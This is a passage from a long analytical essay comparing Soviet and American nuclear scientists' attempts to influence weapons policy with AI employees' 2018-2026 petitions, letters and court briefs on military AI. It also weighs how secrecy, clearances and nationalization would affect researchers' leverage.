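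Gorbachev let Sakharov and his wife return from exile in December 1986. The dissident Anatoly Marchenko had died in prison on 8 December, and his death increased the pressure on Gorbachev to free political prisoners. But three senior officials submitted a report on ending Sakharov's exile the next day, so they had probably started preparing it before Marchenko died. Seven years of protests by Western governments and scientists had made the exile an obstacle to the better relations with the West that Gorbachev wanted. Those protests had not persuaded Brezhnev, Andropov or Chernenko to end it.

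### Why the Academy's refusal to expel him mattered

The Academy's governing Presidium condemned Sakharov in January 1980, but the Academy never expelled him. A Chronicle of Current Events' *Sakharov in exile, January-April 1980* (1980) gives no reason. A likely reason is that members voted on such matters by secret ballot, so the government could not be sure of winning the vote.

The Academy had already rejected a government favourite in 1964, when it considered promoting Nikolai Nuzhdin, a follower of Lysenko, to full membership. Sakharov spoke against him, blaming him for the firing, arrest and even death of real scientists, and the members voted Nuzhdin down. Khrushchev was angry enough to order the KGB to collect damaging material on Sakharov. In a popular story about the later attempts to expel Sakharov, an official asks whether there is any precedent, and Kapitsa replies that Hitler's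 Germany expelled Einstein. (Einstein had resigned first.) Versions of the story differ on when this happened, so it is weak evidence of what stopped the expulsion.

Membership in the Academy of Sciences gave Sakharov a title, a regular income and a continuing connection to his institute. Colleagues from the institute asked for permission to see him in Gorky, and by the end of his exile 17 of them had taken part in 23 visits, according to sakharov.space's *In Exile*. The police turned away almost everyone else. His colleagues brought news of current research, and he published six papers on particle physics and cosmology during his exile.

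Membership in the Academy also gave Sakharov grounds to protest. He demanded an invitation to its general assembly in March 1980 because the Academy's constitution required members to attend. The Presidium replied that "it is not envisaged that you will be in Moscow" and excused him. He pointed out that the Academy was depriving him of a member's rights without expelling him, but the assembly did not discuss his case.

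The Academy could not protect Sakharov from exile, surveillance or force-feeding, but it gave him a way back into public life. Its president, Gury Marchuk, was one of the three officials who signed the December 1986 report. Within two years of Sakharov's return, his colleagues elected him to the Presidium that had once condemned him, as Physics Today's *Sakharov Elected to Presidium of Soviet Academy of Sciences* (1989) reported. In 1989 the Academy sent him to the new Soviet parliament.

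### Little effect on weapons, much more on public debate

The 1968 essay had no visible effect on Soviet weapons decisions. The two superpowers announced talks on limiting missiles and missile defences on 1 July 1968, five days before the Dutch newspaper published the essay. The talks led to the 1972 treaty on missile defence, but the number of Soviet warheads kept growing into the 1980s. Sakharov's wider advice had no visible effect either. In July 1968 he asked Slavsky whether the Soviet Union would invade Czechoslovakia, where a reforming government had abolished censorship. Slavsky said the party had ruled that out unless there was violence, but troops invaded on 21 August.

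Sakharov's public views on arms control first had a plausible effect on policy in February 1987, almost nineteen years after his 1968 essay, when he advised Gorbachev to stop linking missile cuts to missile defence. His years of dissent probably helped, because they had made him famous and shown that he spoke for himself, but Gorbachev also had to be willing to listen.

Dissent did far more to change public debate. Sakharov at first received 20 to 25 letters a day in Gorky, more than half of them from abroad. He sorted the Soviet ones into abuse, support and "discussion", his name for letters from people who were comparing the official press with foreign radio. The last group is the most interesting because its members had started to check the government's account for themselves. The letters are not a fair sample of Soviet opinion, though, since the KGB controlled his mail. A Swedish journalist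 asked twelve people on a Moscow street about Sakharov's Nobel Prize and found that ten were pleased, but twelve is too few to say much about the country.

Abroad, Sakharov made it harder for governments to treat arms control and human rights separately. He argued that a state that could silence its own citizens could not be trusted to keep the peace. In 1973 he urged the U.S. Congress to make better trade terms for the Soviet Union depend on freer emigration. Congress did so the following year, although the measure's sponsors had proposed it before he spoke.

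### Why Khariton and most other designers stayed silent

Khariton had once risked his standing with Beria to protect a colleague who defended genetics, but he did not do the same for Sakharov. When Sakharov told him in May 1968 that he would release an essay through samizdat, Khariton answered, "For God's sake, don't do that." In early June, as the two men travelled to Arzamas-16 in Khariton's railway carriage, Khariton said that Andropov, then head of the KGB, had asked him to get the essay withdrawn. He read it that night and called it "awful", meaning the content, not the style. According to Sakharov's memoirs in Time, Khariton looked crushed when the essay came out abroad. Five years later he signed the letter of the 40.

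Many weapons designers believed that nuclear parity, a rough balance of forces with the United States, was preventing a war. Khariton titled his recollections of Sakharov "For the Sake of Nuclear Parity". *Eta rabota* (Ilkaev, 2021), an article by a senior scientist at Sarov for Sakharov's centenary, describes the work in its title as "practically a war for peace". Sakharov had shared this belief and never wholly gave it up. Slavsky went further and told him that peace would come only when the Soviet Union was stronger than the capitalists. Someone who held either view could see Sakharov's essay as a danger to the country.

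The designers also owed the state a great deal. In 1969 Sakharov gave away his savings of 139,000 roubles, more than an ordinary person would have earned in a century. Slavsky reproached him for criticizing leaders' privileges that he had enjoyed himself. Khariton had more reason than most to be grateful, because the state had trusted him with its most important laboratory despite his Jewish background, his exiled father and his years in England.

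The same background gave Khariton reason to be afraid, but fear explains silence better than it explains signing a letter against a colleague. The dissident writer Lev Kopelev argued in 1975 that refusing to sign such a letter had been dangerous before Stalin's death in 1953, but now risked only temporary disfavour or slight career difficulties. Kopelev wanted people to refuse, so he may have understated the risk. Still, Kapitsa did not sign in 1973 and remained director of his institute. Khariton may have signed because he agreed with the letter, or to protect Arzamas-16 from suspicion after its most famous scientist had turned against the government.

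Junior scientists had more to lose. In a discussion published by the National Security Archive, one participant recalls a warning from the 1950s: "If you want to make science your career, don't make speeches." He adds that some scientists joined the Communist Party in the early 1960s hoping to change it from within, which may be one reason so few spoke out.

Secrecy also limited what each scientist knew. A designer understood his own bomb but might know little about the plans for using it. Sakharov was alarmed when Slavsky told him in 1968 that the Soviet Union would answer any nuclear attack by striking with everything it had. He was one of the country's most decorated weapons scientists and had spent 20 years in the programme, so if this shocked him, his colleagues may not have known it either. Scientists could not easily find out who shared their doubts. When Sakharov discussed his essay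 with Roy Medvedev, they wrote notes in case the KGB was listening.

Finally, a designer with doubts had no independent organization to join. When Sakharov collected signatures for Zhores Medvedev in 1970, only a handful of scientists signed at work. According to his account on sakharov.space, most people signed in his flat or in Chalidze's room. The Academy's secret ballot let members resist quietly but could not help them organize.

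These reasons are hard to rank. Khariton's reaction to the essay suggests he really disagreed with it, but he was speaking to a man under KGB investigation and may have been careful. In the 1990s, near the end of his life, he wrote that he was no longer sure humanity was mature enough to control nuclear energy. He may have had these doubts for years or developed them only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

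### Five collective actions by AI employees

AI employees have organized in ways that Soviet designers could not. The table compares the employees' main collective actions on military use and the pace of AI development.

| Action | Signers | Demand | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven letter, 2018 | About 4,000 Google employees | Leave a Pentagon programme that analysed drone footage | Google let the contract end; other companies took over |
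| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI by 10 March | Refuse the Pentagon's terms on mass surveillance and autonomous killing | Both companies signed deals with the Pentagon |
| Court brief, March 2026 | More than 30 employees of Google and OpenAI | End the blacklisting of Anthropic | One court ruled for Anthropic, another against |
| Letter on classified work, April 2026 | More than 580 Google employees at first, about 1,000 by early May | Refuse classified military work | Google signed the deal within days |
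| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies | US support for an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

Only the Maven letter clearly got what its signers asked for, but Amazon and Microsoft later took over the work, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026).

The open letter "We Will Not Be Divided" came out in late February 2026, as the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic approached. It urged Google and OpenAI to reject the same two military uses that Anthropic had. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reports that about half the signers withheld their names from the public, but all were verified employees. On 27 February, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would set the same limits as Anthropic. OpenAI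 had its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed.

The letter may still have had some effect on OpenAI. Altman later apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal, and the company revised the wording on surveillance. But customers were boycotting ChatGPT and the press was critical at the same time, so the employees' letter was not the only pressure on the company.

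The court brief had a narrower goal, which was to win relief for Anthropic, a rival company. Its signers, who included Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, gave the judges an industry view from outside Anthropic, warning that punishing the company would damage American competitiveness. But the San Francisco judge who ruled for Anthropic relied largely on the government's own files, so the brief probably made little difference to the result.

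### Why Google's answer changed

In April 2026, Google's staff tried to repeat their success of 2018. Google was negotiating to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks, and hundreds of employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse. They argued that Google could not monitor its models on networks cut off from the internet, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Without monitoring, the company would have to trust the Pentagon's word.

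Google signed anyway and told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. The contract states that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that legal experts found no enforceable duty to respect those limits. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, said Google must also remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use the government wants. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, publicly called it "shameful".

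The 2026 letter had much less support relative to the size of the company. The parent company, Alphabet, employed about 85,000 people in early 2018 and about 190,000 by 2026, so the share of the workforce that signed fell from nearly 5% to about 0.5%. The comparison is rough because the later signers included many AI specialists who would be harder to replace than the average employee.

Google had also made it harder for staff to organize. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that the company had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. She and a current DeepMind researcher both thought that layoffs and automation had weakened employees' position. Managers never clearly told staff about the negotiations or the deal, so some had not heard of the letter. The researcher said employees should use "the little leverage that exists" to press for more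 openness.

Refusing military work had also become riskier for Google. In 2018 it could leave Maven and lose one contract. By April 2026 the government had blacklisted Anthropic for insisting on limits, while OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms. Google's leaders could tell staff that refusing would endanger the whole business and would not stop the military from getting AI elsewhere. The threat of blacklisting probably mattered more than the weaker petition, because it made agreeing with the employees more dangerous however many of them signed.

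### What the 1,171 signers asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has the most signers, and the most senior, of the four actions in 2026. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They warn that automated AI research could speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace that research deliberately. Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they are not asking anyone to slow down now.

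A public statement that an AI company endorses is more advice to the government than dissent. The company's employees take little risk by signing it, and it puts no pressure on the company to change its own plans. But officials cannot dismiss it as the view of a few unhappy staff.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to establish "common knowledge", meaning that people in the industry would know that others shared their concern, and would know that those others knew this too. Soviet designers had no safe way to find out whether their colleagues shared their concerns. Schulman also wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

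The signers explain that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Similar pressure kept Soviet designers at work, because they believed in parity. Because of this pressure, the signers address the government, which could negotiate with other countries.

The US government has not clearly answered their request. The White House Accord that AI companies signed two months later led to plans for internal safety teams and outside auditors. These measures might make each company safer, but they don't give anyone a way to slow the whole field.

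### What secrecy would change

AI employees could organize these protests because they knew, or could find out, roughly what their companies were doing. Secrecy would limit what they knew and what they could tell others.

The most serious penalty is prosecution. The Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime to give national defence information to people not entitled to it, with up to ten years in prison for each offence. It applies to company employees as well as officials, and courts have not accepted good motives as a defence. In 2018 a judge sentenced Reality Winner, who worked for an NSA contractor, to more than five years in prison for sending a news website a secret report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems. A related law covers classified information about codes and code-breaking, so it could apply to some AI research in cryptography.

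The U.S. government cannot classify everything a private laboratory discovers. A 2009 executive order lets it classify only information that it owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act treats information about their design as secret from the moment someone creates it, even without government help. In 1979 the government used this law to stop The Progressive magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. No such law covers AI, but if Congress passed one, researchers could break the law by publishing their own ideas.

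Researchers with the most sensitive access would also face the kind of prepublication review that Frank Snepp skipped. The reviewers are supposed to remove only secrets. But a review can take months, so a warning about a model might appear after the government has started using it.

Losing a security clearance can end a career without a trial. In 1954 the United States revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war. Engelsberg Ideas' *Sakharov and Oppenheimer* attributes this to his opposition to a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The official case also relied heavily on his past links with communists. In 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, acknowledged that the process had been biased and unfair. Oppenheimer kept his freedom and could still lecture, but the government no longer asked for his advice.

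Even people with clearances may see only what they need for their own work. An engineer who improved a model's ability to analyse images might never learn that the military was using it to choose targets. Some of this has already happened at Google, where the DeepMind researcher said employees could not see or verify how the military used their models. Under wider secrecy, there might be nobody who knew both a model's weaknesses and how the military used it.

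### Which rules bind company staff today

The answer depends mainly on whether an employee has a clearance.

| Restriction | Staff without a clearance | Staff with a clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution under the Espionage Act | Possible if they obtain and disclose defence secrets | Applies |
| Government review before publication | Does not apply | Applies to those with the most sensitive access |
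| Losing a clearance | Does not apply | Applies |
| Limits on learning what colleagues know | Company rules, and no access to classified projects | Access only to what their work requires |
| Confidentiality agreements and trade secret law | Apply | Apply |

Staff without a clearance can criticize their company's military contracts without breaking secrecy law, as Turner did. But if they publish internal documents to prove their point, the company can fire or sue them, and stealing trade secrets can be a crime. Federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime, but not people who give it to a newspaper.

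The constitutional right to free speech usually doesn't protect employees from a private employer, because it restricts only the government. State law can help. California, for example, bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities. But employees can still lose their jobs for protesting at work, as when Google dismissed about 50 people in 2024 over sit-ins against its cloud computing contract with Israel.

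Nationalization would give researchers a protection they now lack. As government employees, they could claim a constitutional right to speak as citizens on matters of public concern, which the Supreme Court recognized in *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968). That right does not cover what employees say as part of their official duties, as the court ruled in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), and it would not let them reveal classified information. A researcher at a secret national laboratory could argue in public that AI was moving too fast, but could go to prison for publishing classified test results as evidence.

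## How far does the Soviet comparison hold for AI?

The Soviet Union was a dictatorship, so its scientists' failures might have little bearing on researchers in a democracy. The United States is a useful test case because it also built nuclear weapons in secret and under military direction, but had independent courts, contested elections and a free press. Where American weapons scientists failed in the same way, dictatorship is unlikely to be the main reason.

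### The American objections of 1945

An army general, Leslie Groves, ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme. The project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago designed reactors. On 11 June 1945 seven of the laboratory's scientists, led by the German refugee James Franck, completed a secret report for the government.

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed to stop one. It proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. Even if international control was hopeless and a race was inevitable, it argued, the United States should delay the race, because other countries would try harder once they knew that the bomb worked. The report estimated that those countries would need three or four years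 to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

The scientists said they did not presume "to speak authoritatively on problems of national and international policy". Military censors altered the report in ink anyway. One reworded a passage that said the government should not leave the decision to "military tacticians alone", and blotted out another sentence.

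The report had little chance of success. The Interim Committee, which was led by Secretary of War Henry Stimson and advised on atomic policy, had already concluded on 1 June that the United States should bomb Japan as soon as possible without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Four scientists on its advisory panel, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, then considered a demonstration and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Von Hippel (2024), in *Not just Oppenheimer*, objects that the committee had asked them only whether a demonstration could make Japan surrender, not what the Soviet Union would conclude from a surprise attack.

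Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's group who had first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, tried to reach President Truman directly that spring but got only as far as James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Byrnes later wrote that Szilard's "desire to participate in policymaking" had made a bad impression on him. Sixteen years after their meeting, Khrushchev expressed much the same view more rudely when he said "Leave politics to us".

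Szilard then gathered 69 co-signers in Chicago for *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), which argued that atomic attacks on Japan could not be justified until the United States had published its peace terms and given Japan a chance to surrender. Groves insisted that the petition go through the chain of command, and did not send it to Stimson's office until August. An assistant filed it as secret, so neither Stimson nor Truman saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). At the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee, officers had stopped people from circulating it because it implied that the project had a usable weapon. Groves later looked for evidence he could use to punish Szilard, but found none. Many of the less famous signers could not get the clearances they needed to stay in weapons work.

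Better access to leaders didn't help either. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Churchill and Roosevelt and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before an arms race began. Roosevelt seemed sympathetic, but the next month he and Churchill secretly agreed to tell nobody and to put Bohr under surveillance.

### What changed once the secret was out

After Hiroshima, American scientists had much more success. In autumn 1945 the War Department backed a bill that many of the younger ones feared would put even university research under military secrecy. Oppenheimer supported the bill, but scientists who opposed it sent representatives to Washington, opened an office within a month and formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists. Journalists and members of Congress were eager to meet them. The bill stalled, and in 1946 Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission instead.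 The group, now called the Federation of American Scientists, also works on AI and published *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* in 2026.

This is the best evidence that secrecy itself had limited the scientists' leverage, because the government and many of the scientists were the same as a few months earlier. But the evidence isn't conclusive, since the war had ended and the scientists now had to persuade Congress instead of a president and his generals.

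The new Atomic Energy Commission did not protect scientists from the security system. In 1954 it revoked Oppenheimer's clearance one day before his consulting contract expired, so the revocation disgraced him more than it kept secrets from him. The decision also violated the commission's own regulations, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022). As Engelsberg Ideas notes, the security services watched both Oppenheimer and Sakharov.

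### Science advisers, test bans and missile defence

American scientists had more influence when the president gave them an official role. President Eisenhower wanted a test ban, but his early advisers, notably Lewis Strauss and Edward Teller, resisted it, according to *Eisenhower, science advice, and the nuclear test-ban debate, 1945-1963*. In late 1957 Eisenhower set up the President's Science Advisory Committee, which gave him different advice.

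The President's Science Advisory Committee (1959) recorded the steps toward test-ban negotiations in a secret memo. In January 1958, one of its panels called for studies of what each superpower would lose from a halt in testing and whether monitors could detect cheating. A working group under the physicist Hans Bethe reported in March, but according to the State Department's *Conclusions of the Ad Hoc Working Group*, its members could not agree on whether a halt would be a net military advantage. The committee met in Puerto Rico in April and decided that a halt would be an advantage because it would preserve American technical superiority for at least several years. That summer, a committee member led the American delegation to a meeting in Geneva, where Western and Soviet experts agreed that monitoring was feasible. On 22 August, Eisenhower (1958) cited their conclusion in *Statement by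 the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* when he proposed negotiations.

Kurchatov failed to talk Khrushchev out of new tests only weeks later. The American advisers had an easier task because their president already wanted an agreement. They also recommended a halt only after the United States had finished its current tests. *Eisenhower's Scientists* argues that scientists have most influence when they work through official channels on complex questions where leaders depend on them. Velikhov's success with Gorbachev fits that description too.

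Honest technical advice could also work against the policy the advisers wanted. Data from American tests in late 1958 showed that the Geneva experts' conclusions about underground explosions needed substantial revision. The committee published this finding in January 1959, which helped opponents of a complete test ban.

Missile defence allows a closer comparison, because scientists in both countries made the same argument against it within a year of each other. In 1967 President Johnson decided to build a defence system although his science advisers had told him that an enemy could easily defeat it. That July Sakharov made the same case in his secret letter, and the Soviet leadership refused to let him publish an article. Bethe and another government adviser, Richard Garwin, published their own article in *Scientific American* in March 1968 and kept their careers.

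People living near the proposed American sites were already protesting, because the interceptors would carry nuclear warheads. Garwin and Bethe's article gave interested members of Congress the technical arguments. Senate opinion shifted so far that the vice president had to break a tie to save the funding, and the Nixon administration decided to trade the system away in talks with the Soviet Union. Von Hippel concludes from cases like this that scientists can change nuclear policy when the public is interested. But even American advisers depended on the president for access. Nixon abolished the science committee in 1973, probably in part because some members had publicly opposed his projects.

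### Limits that appeared in both countries

| Limit | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders kept scientists out of policy | Byrnes rebuffed Szilard, 1945 | Khrushchev rebuked Sakharov, 1961 |
| One official could block a warning | Groves delayed the petition | Slavsky refused to cancel the duplicate test, 1962 |
| The state could withdraw access | Oppenheimer, 1954 | Sakharov, 1968 |
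| Quiet exits changed little | Joseph Rotblat, 1944 | Landau, 1953 |

Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos after learning that Germany had no serious bomb project. Von Hippel calls him the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds, and the project continued without him.

Secrecy also kept colleagues in both countries from knowing about each other's work. Many Manhattan Project workers did not know they were building a bomb, so they could not object to its use. CERN Courier quotes John Simpson, a young physicist at the Chicago laboratory, who recalled not knowing what Franck and Szilard were doing there.

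These shared limits probably come from secrecy and military direction, which both let a few officials decide who may know about a project and who may comment on it. But the two countries were also racing each other for most of this period, and fear of falling behind could make any leader reject advice to hold back. The evidence can't fully separate these causes. Dictatorship better explains how harshly the Soviet state punished dissent, and why Sakharov had no legislature to turn to when Khrushchev refused him.

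### Did the scientists misread Washington?

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis blame the American scientists' failures on how they approached the government. Their report, *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*, concludes that "in order to reliably affect decision-making, you must yourself be the decision ..." (quoted in Langosco 2022, *Linkpost*). They think expertise, prestige, good arguments and access to leaders are not enough.

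*Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (Lerangis, Palladium, 2021) attributes Szilard's failure to the way Washington judged ideas. In 1920s Berlin, physicists judged each other's ideas directly, so the unknown Szilard could win respect by being right. Officials in Washington received many exaggerated claims and relied on the chain of command to sort them. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran wartime research, disregarded an unofficial copy of a British report that said a bomb was feasible, and went to Roosevelt only when the official copy arrived months later. Yet Bush had started his own research organization in 1940 by going around official channels. A close aide of Roosevelt's prepared the way, and the president approved the plan in under ten minutes.

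Bush understood Washington better than Szilard did, but he also asked for less. He wanted control over developing weapons and generally left their use to politicians and generals. When he did try to influence policy, he had little more success than Szilard. In September 1944 he and his deputy, James Conant, suggested to Stimson that the United States demonstrate the bomb before using it on Japanese cities and share scientific information through an international body, but neither happened.

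A commenter on Langosco's post replies that Bohr and Szilard failed mainly because their task was very hard. Politicians and generals had no reason to treat physicists as authorities on war. Luck mattered too, since Roosevelt died in April 1945 just as Szilard was trying to get a memo to him. Other scientists have succeeded when their conclusions were closer to what governments wanted. The commenter's examples include the 1975 Asilomar conference on the safety of genetic engineering and the 1987 Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer.

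Langosco accepts that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they work in, but is not fully convinced that they must hold power themselves. The Soviet record supports that position. Velikhov got American seismologists into Kazakhstan without having the final say, because he knew whom to ask and how much Gorbachev would concede. But his influence was unreliable because it depended on Gorbachev staying in power. Running a company does not guarantee influence either. Amodei was Anthropic's decision-maker when it refused the Pentagon's terms, and the Pentagon went to another supplier.

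### Six differences between the physicists and AI researchers

The table shows how each difference affects AI researchers' leverage now, and whether that effect would last under the three forms of state control.

| Difference | Effect now | Nationalization | Military direction | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts and elections | Raises leverage | Mostly lasts | Weaker | Mostly lost |
| Free press | Raises it | Lasts | Lasts | Lost, apart from leaks |
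| Private capital | Mixed | Lost | Lasts | Lasts |
| Rival employers | Raises it | Lost if the state takes every laboratory | Weaker if all accept the same terms | Only employers with secret work |
| General-purpose technology | Mixed | Lasts if the state keeps selling to the public | Weaker | Lost for secret models |
| Speed of progress | Mixed | Lasts | Lasts | Lasts, perhaps at a slower pace |

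**Courts and elections.** Anthropic has won one major ruling against the government and lost another, whereas Soviet scientists had no independent court to go to. But judges often defer to the military, and the government can withhold secret evidence. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the air force withhold a report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilians who died in it. The air force declassified the report decades later, and it contained little about the secret equipment on board. Elections can raise or lower scientists' leverage, but voters can only oppose programmes they know about. President Johnson overruled his advisers on missile defence partly because Nixon was accusing him of falling behind the Soviet Union. Voters near the planned sites then helped turn Congress against it.

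**A free press**

Garwin and Bethe could publish in Scientific American in 1968 because their argument did not depend on secrets. In 1950, the Atomic Energy Commission had made the magazine cut passages from Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb and burn 3,000 printed copies. AI researchers without a clearance face no such review today, but they would if their work became secret.

**Private capital.** Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, sees private money as the main difference between AI and the Manhattan Project. Stopping AI development might crash the stock market, which cancelling the bomb would not have done. Researchers who want to slow down therefore face opposition from investors, and often have their own shares to lose. But private money also lets a company survive without the government's approval and pay for a long lawsuit. Nationalization would remove the investors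 but might replace them with a ministry like Slavsky's, which also wanted the work to continue.

An AI researcher can leave for a competitor and do similar work, whereas a bomb designer who left the Soviet or American programme had to change subject. Poneman (2024) argues in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that governments can no longer monopolize AI development as the United States did with the bomb. If so, researchers would still have other employers to go to if the US government took over AI development at home, but those employers might be abroad, and export rules could stop researchers from using what they knew.

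AI is a general-purpose technology, so an AI company can have many customers, whereas a bomb laboratory has only one. Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon because it could still sell Claude to businesses. But a researcher who makes a model better at writing software for those businesses also makes it better for the military. Sakharov could leave weapons work for cosmology, but an AI researcher who moves to a civilian team may still be improving a military product.

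**Speed of progress.** The 1955 hydrogen bomb design remained useful for years, so the state could do without its designers. An AI model falls behind within months, so a government that seized one would soon need people or AI agents to build the next one. This gives AI researchers more leverage than the weapons scientists had, as long as agents cannot replace them. However, fast progress also leaves less time for persuasion. Almost five years passed between Sakharov's letter on missile defence and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. If a warning about an AI model took that long to have an effect, hardly anyone would still be using the model.

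Rival employers and the press probably add the most to AI researchers' leverage today. Nationalization could leave researchers with no rival employer to move to, and secrecy could keep them from talking to the press. A project that was both nationalized and secret would therefore put them much closer to the Soviet physicists' position than either change alone would.

### Are nuclear analogies for AI misleading?

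Many critics think comparing AI with nuclear weapons does more harm than good. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that such comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. She accepts that both technologies give individuals enormous responsibility. The American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that may eventually harm millions of people. But a nuclear attack kills directly, whereas the harm from AI comes later, when people misuse a released model. She cites two other experts who say releasing a powerful capability for the public to use and improve has no nuclear equivalent.

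This criticism is convincing about the technologies and their dangers. The comparison between Soviet physicists and AI researchers is narrower, because it concerns the relationship between a government and the people who build something it wants. For example, secrecy can stop researchers from warning the public about a chatbot as well as a bomb.

Gibbons's point about public release does matter for leverage, though. Public release gives AI researchers a decision to argue over that the physicists never had, and it lets outsiders test the product and find out whether a warning was right. But a secret military model might never be released publicly, and the president would make the decision instead of a chief executive, whom staff can threaten to leave. Gibbons's objection is therefore strongest for today's AI companies and weaker for the kind of state project that would most resemble the Soviet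 one.

CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* objects to equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack, and suggests that nuclear winter is a closer comparison. Sakharov's objection to nuclear testing also centred on slow, scattered harm, which Khrushchev found easier to set aside than the American threat. State leaders may likewise set aside researchers' warnings of gradual harm from AI.

*The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks. For researchers' leverage, the American cases partly support putting domestic governance first, since the scientists of 1945 got Congress to put atomic energy under civilian control but never won the international control they wanted more.

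### How much can so few cases show?

The Soviet and American cases are too few to give a reliable success rate. Of the six Soviet internal warnings between 1954 and 1967, one probably helped change a decision. Even if the six were independent and a fair sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from under 1% to 64%. They are neither independent nor a fair sample, since most came from the same few people and went to the same leader.

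Several groups can also claim credit for the same decision, so adding up their claims would overstate their total influence. The 1963 partial test ban is an example. The chemist Linus Pauling and his allies collected 11,000 scientists' signatures against atmospheric testing, and a Senate subcommittee questioned him in 1960 about whether communists had helped. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in the same year as the ban. Adamsky and Sakharov had recommended a similar ban from inside the Soviet programme, American advisers had spent years on how to monitor one, and the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev.

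The records are uneven too. The original Franck Report survives in the American archives with the censor's ink on it, but Khrushchev's jellyfish remark comes from Sakharov's memory. Memoirs are also skewed towards famous people and tidy stories. Szilard is famous for opposing the bombing of Japan, but according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, he urged Vannevar Bush in January 1944 to speed up work on the bomb because he thought the public would not understand its power unless it was used in the war. The junior signers of his petition, who had less protection than he did, left far less evidence of the consequences they faced for signing.

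Finally, the comparison may make scientists look less powerful than they are, because both superpowers succeeded in building the bomb. The political scientist Jacques Hymans studied projects in Iraq, China, Yugoslavia and Argentina, and found that at least half of the nuclear weapons projects launched since 1970 had failed. He argues that rulers often ruined their projects by undermining their scientists' professionalism. Badly managed scientists did worse work, which affected the outcome even when they did not refuse or protest. A government that took over an AI laboratory and treated its staff the same way could keep all of them and still fall behind.

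## What would protect researchers' voice, and should they have it?

A government that wants good work from its scientists has a practical reason to let them speak. Whether they deserve a say in defence policy is a harder question, because nobody elected them.

### The Pentagon's case

Voters elect the leaders who decide how a democracy's armed forces fight and can vote them out, but they cannot remove an AI company's engineers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo against Anthropic, made this argument in February 2026. He said the Pentagon would not let any company "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed". According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), he agreed that military AI needs guardrails, but wanted them "tuned for military applications". He said Congress had already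 passed laws on surveillance and the Pentagon had long had its own rules on autonomous weapons.

History supports Michael. Private companies have supplied the American military with radar, jet engines and GPS, and an opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) points out that none of them could veto how the military used these technologies. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to Trump, filed a court brief supporting the Pentagon. In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, the institute's chief legal officer, O'Neill (2026), writes that a company cannot market itself as indispensable to the country and then decide when the country may use its technology for national defence.

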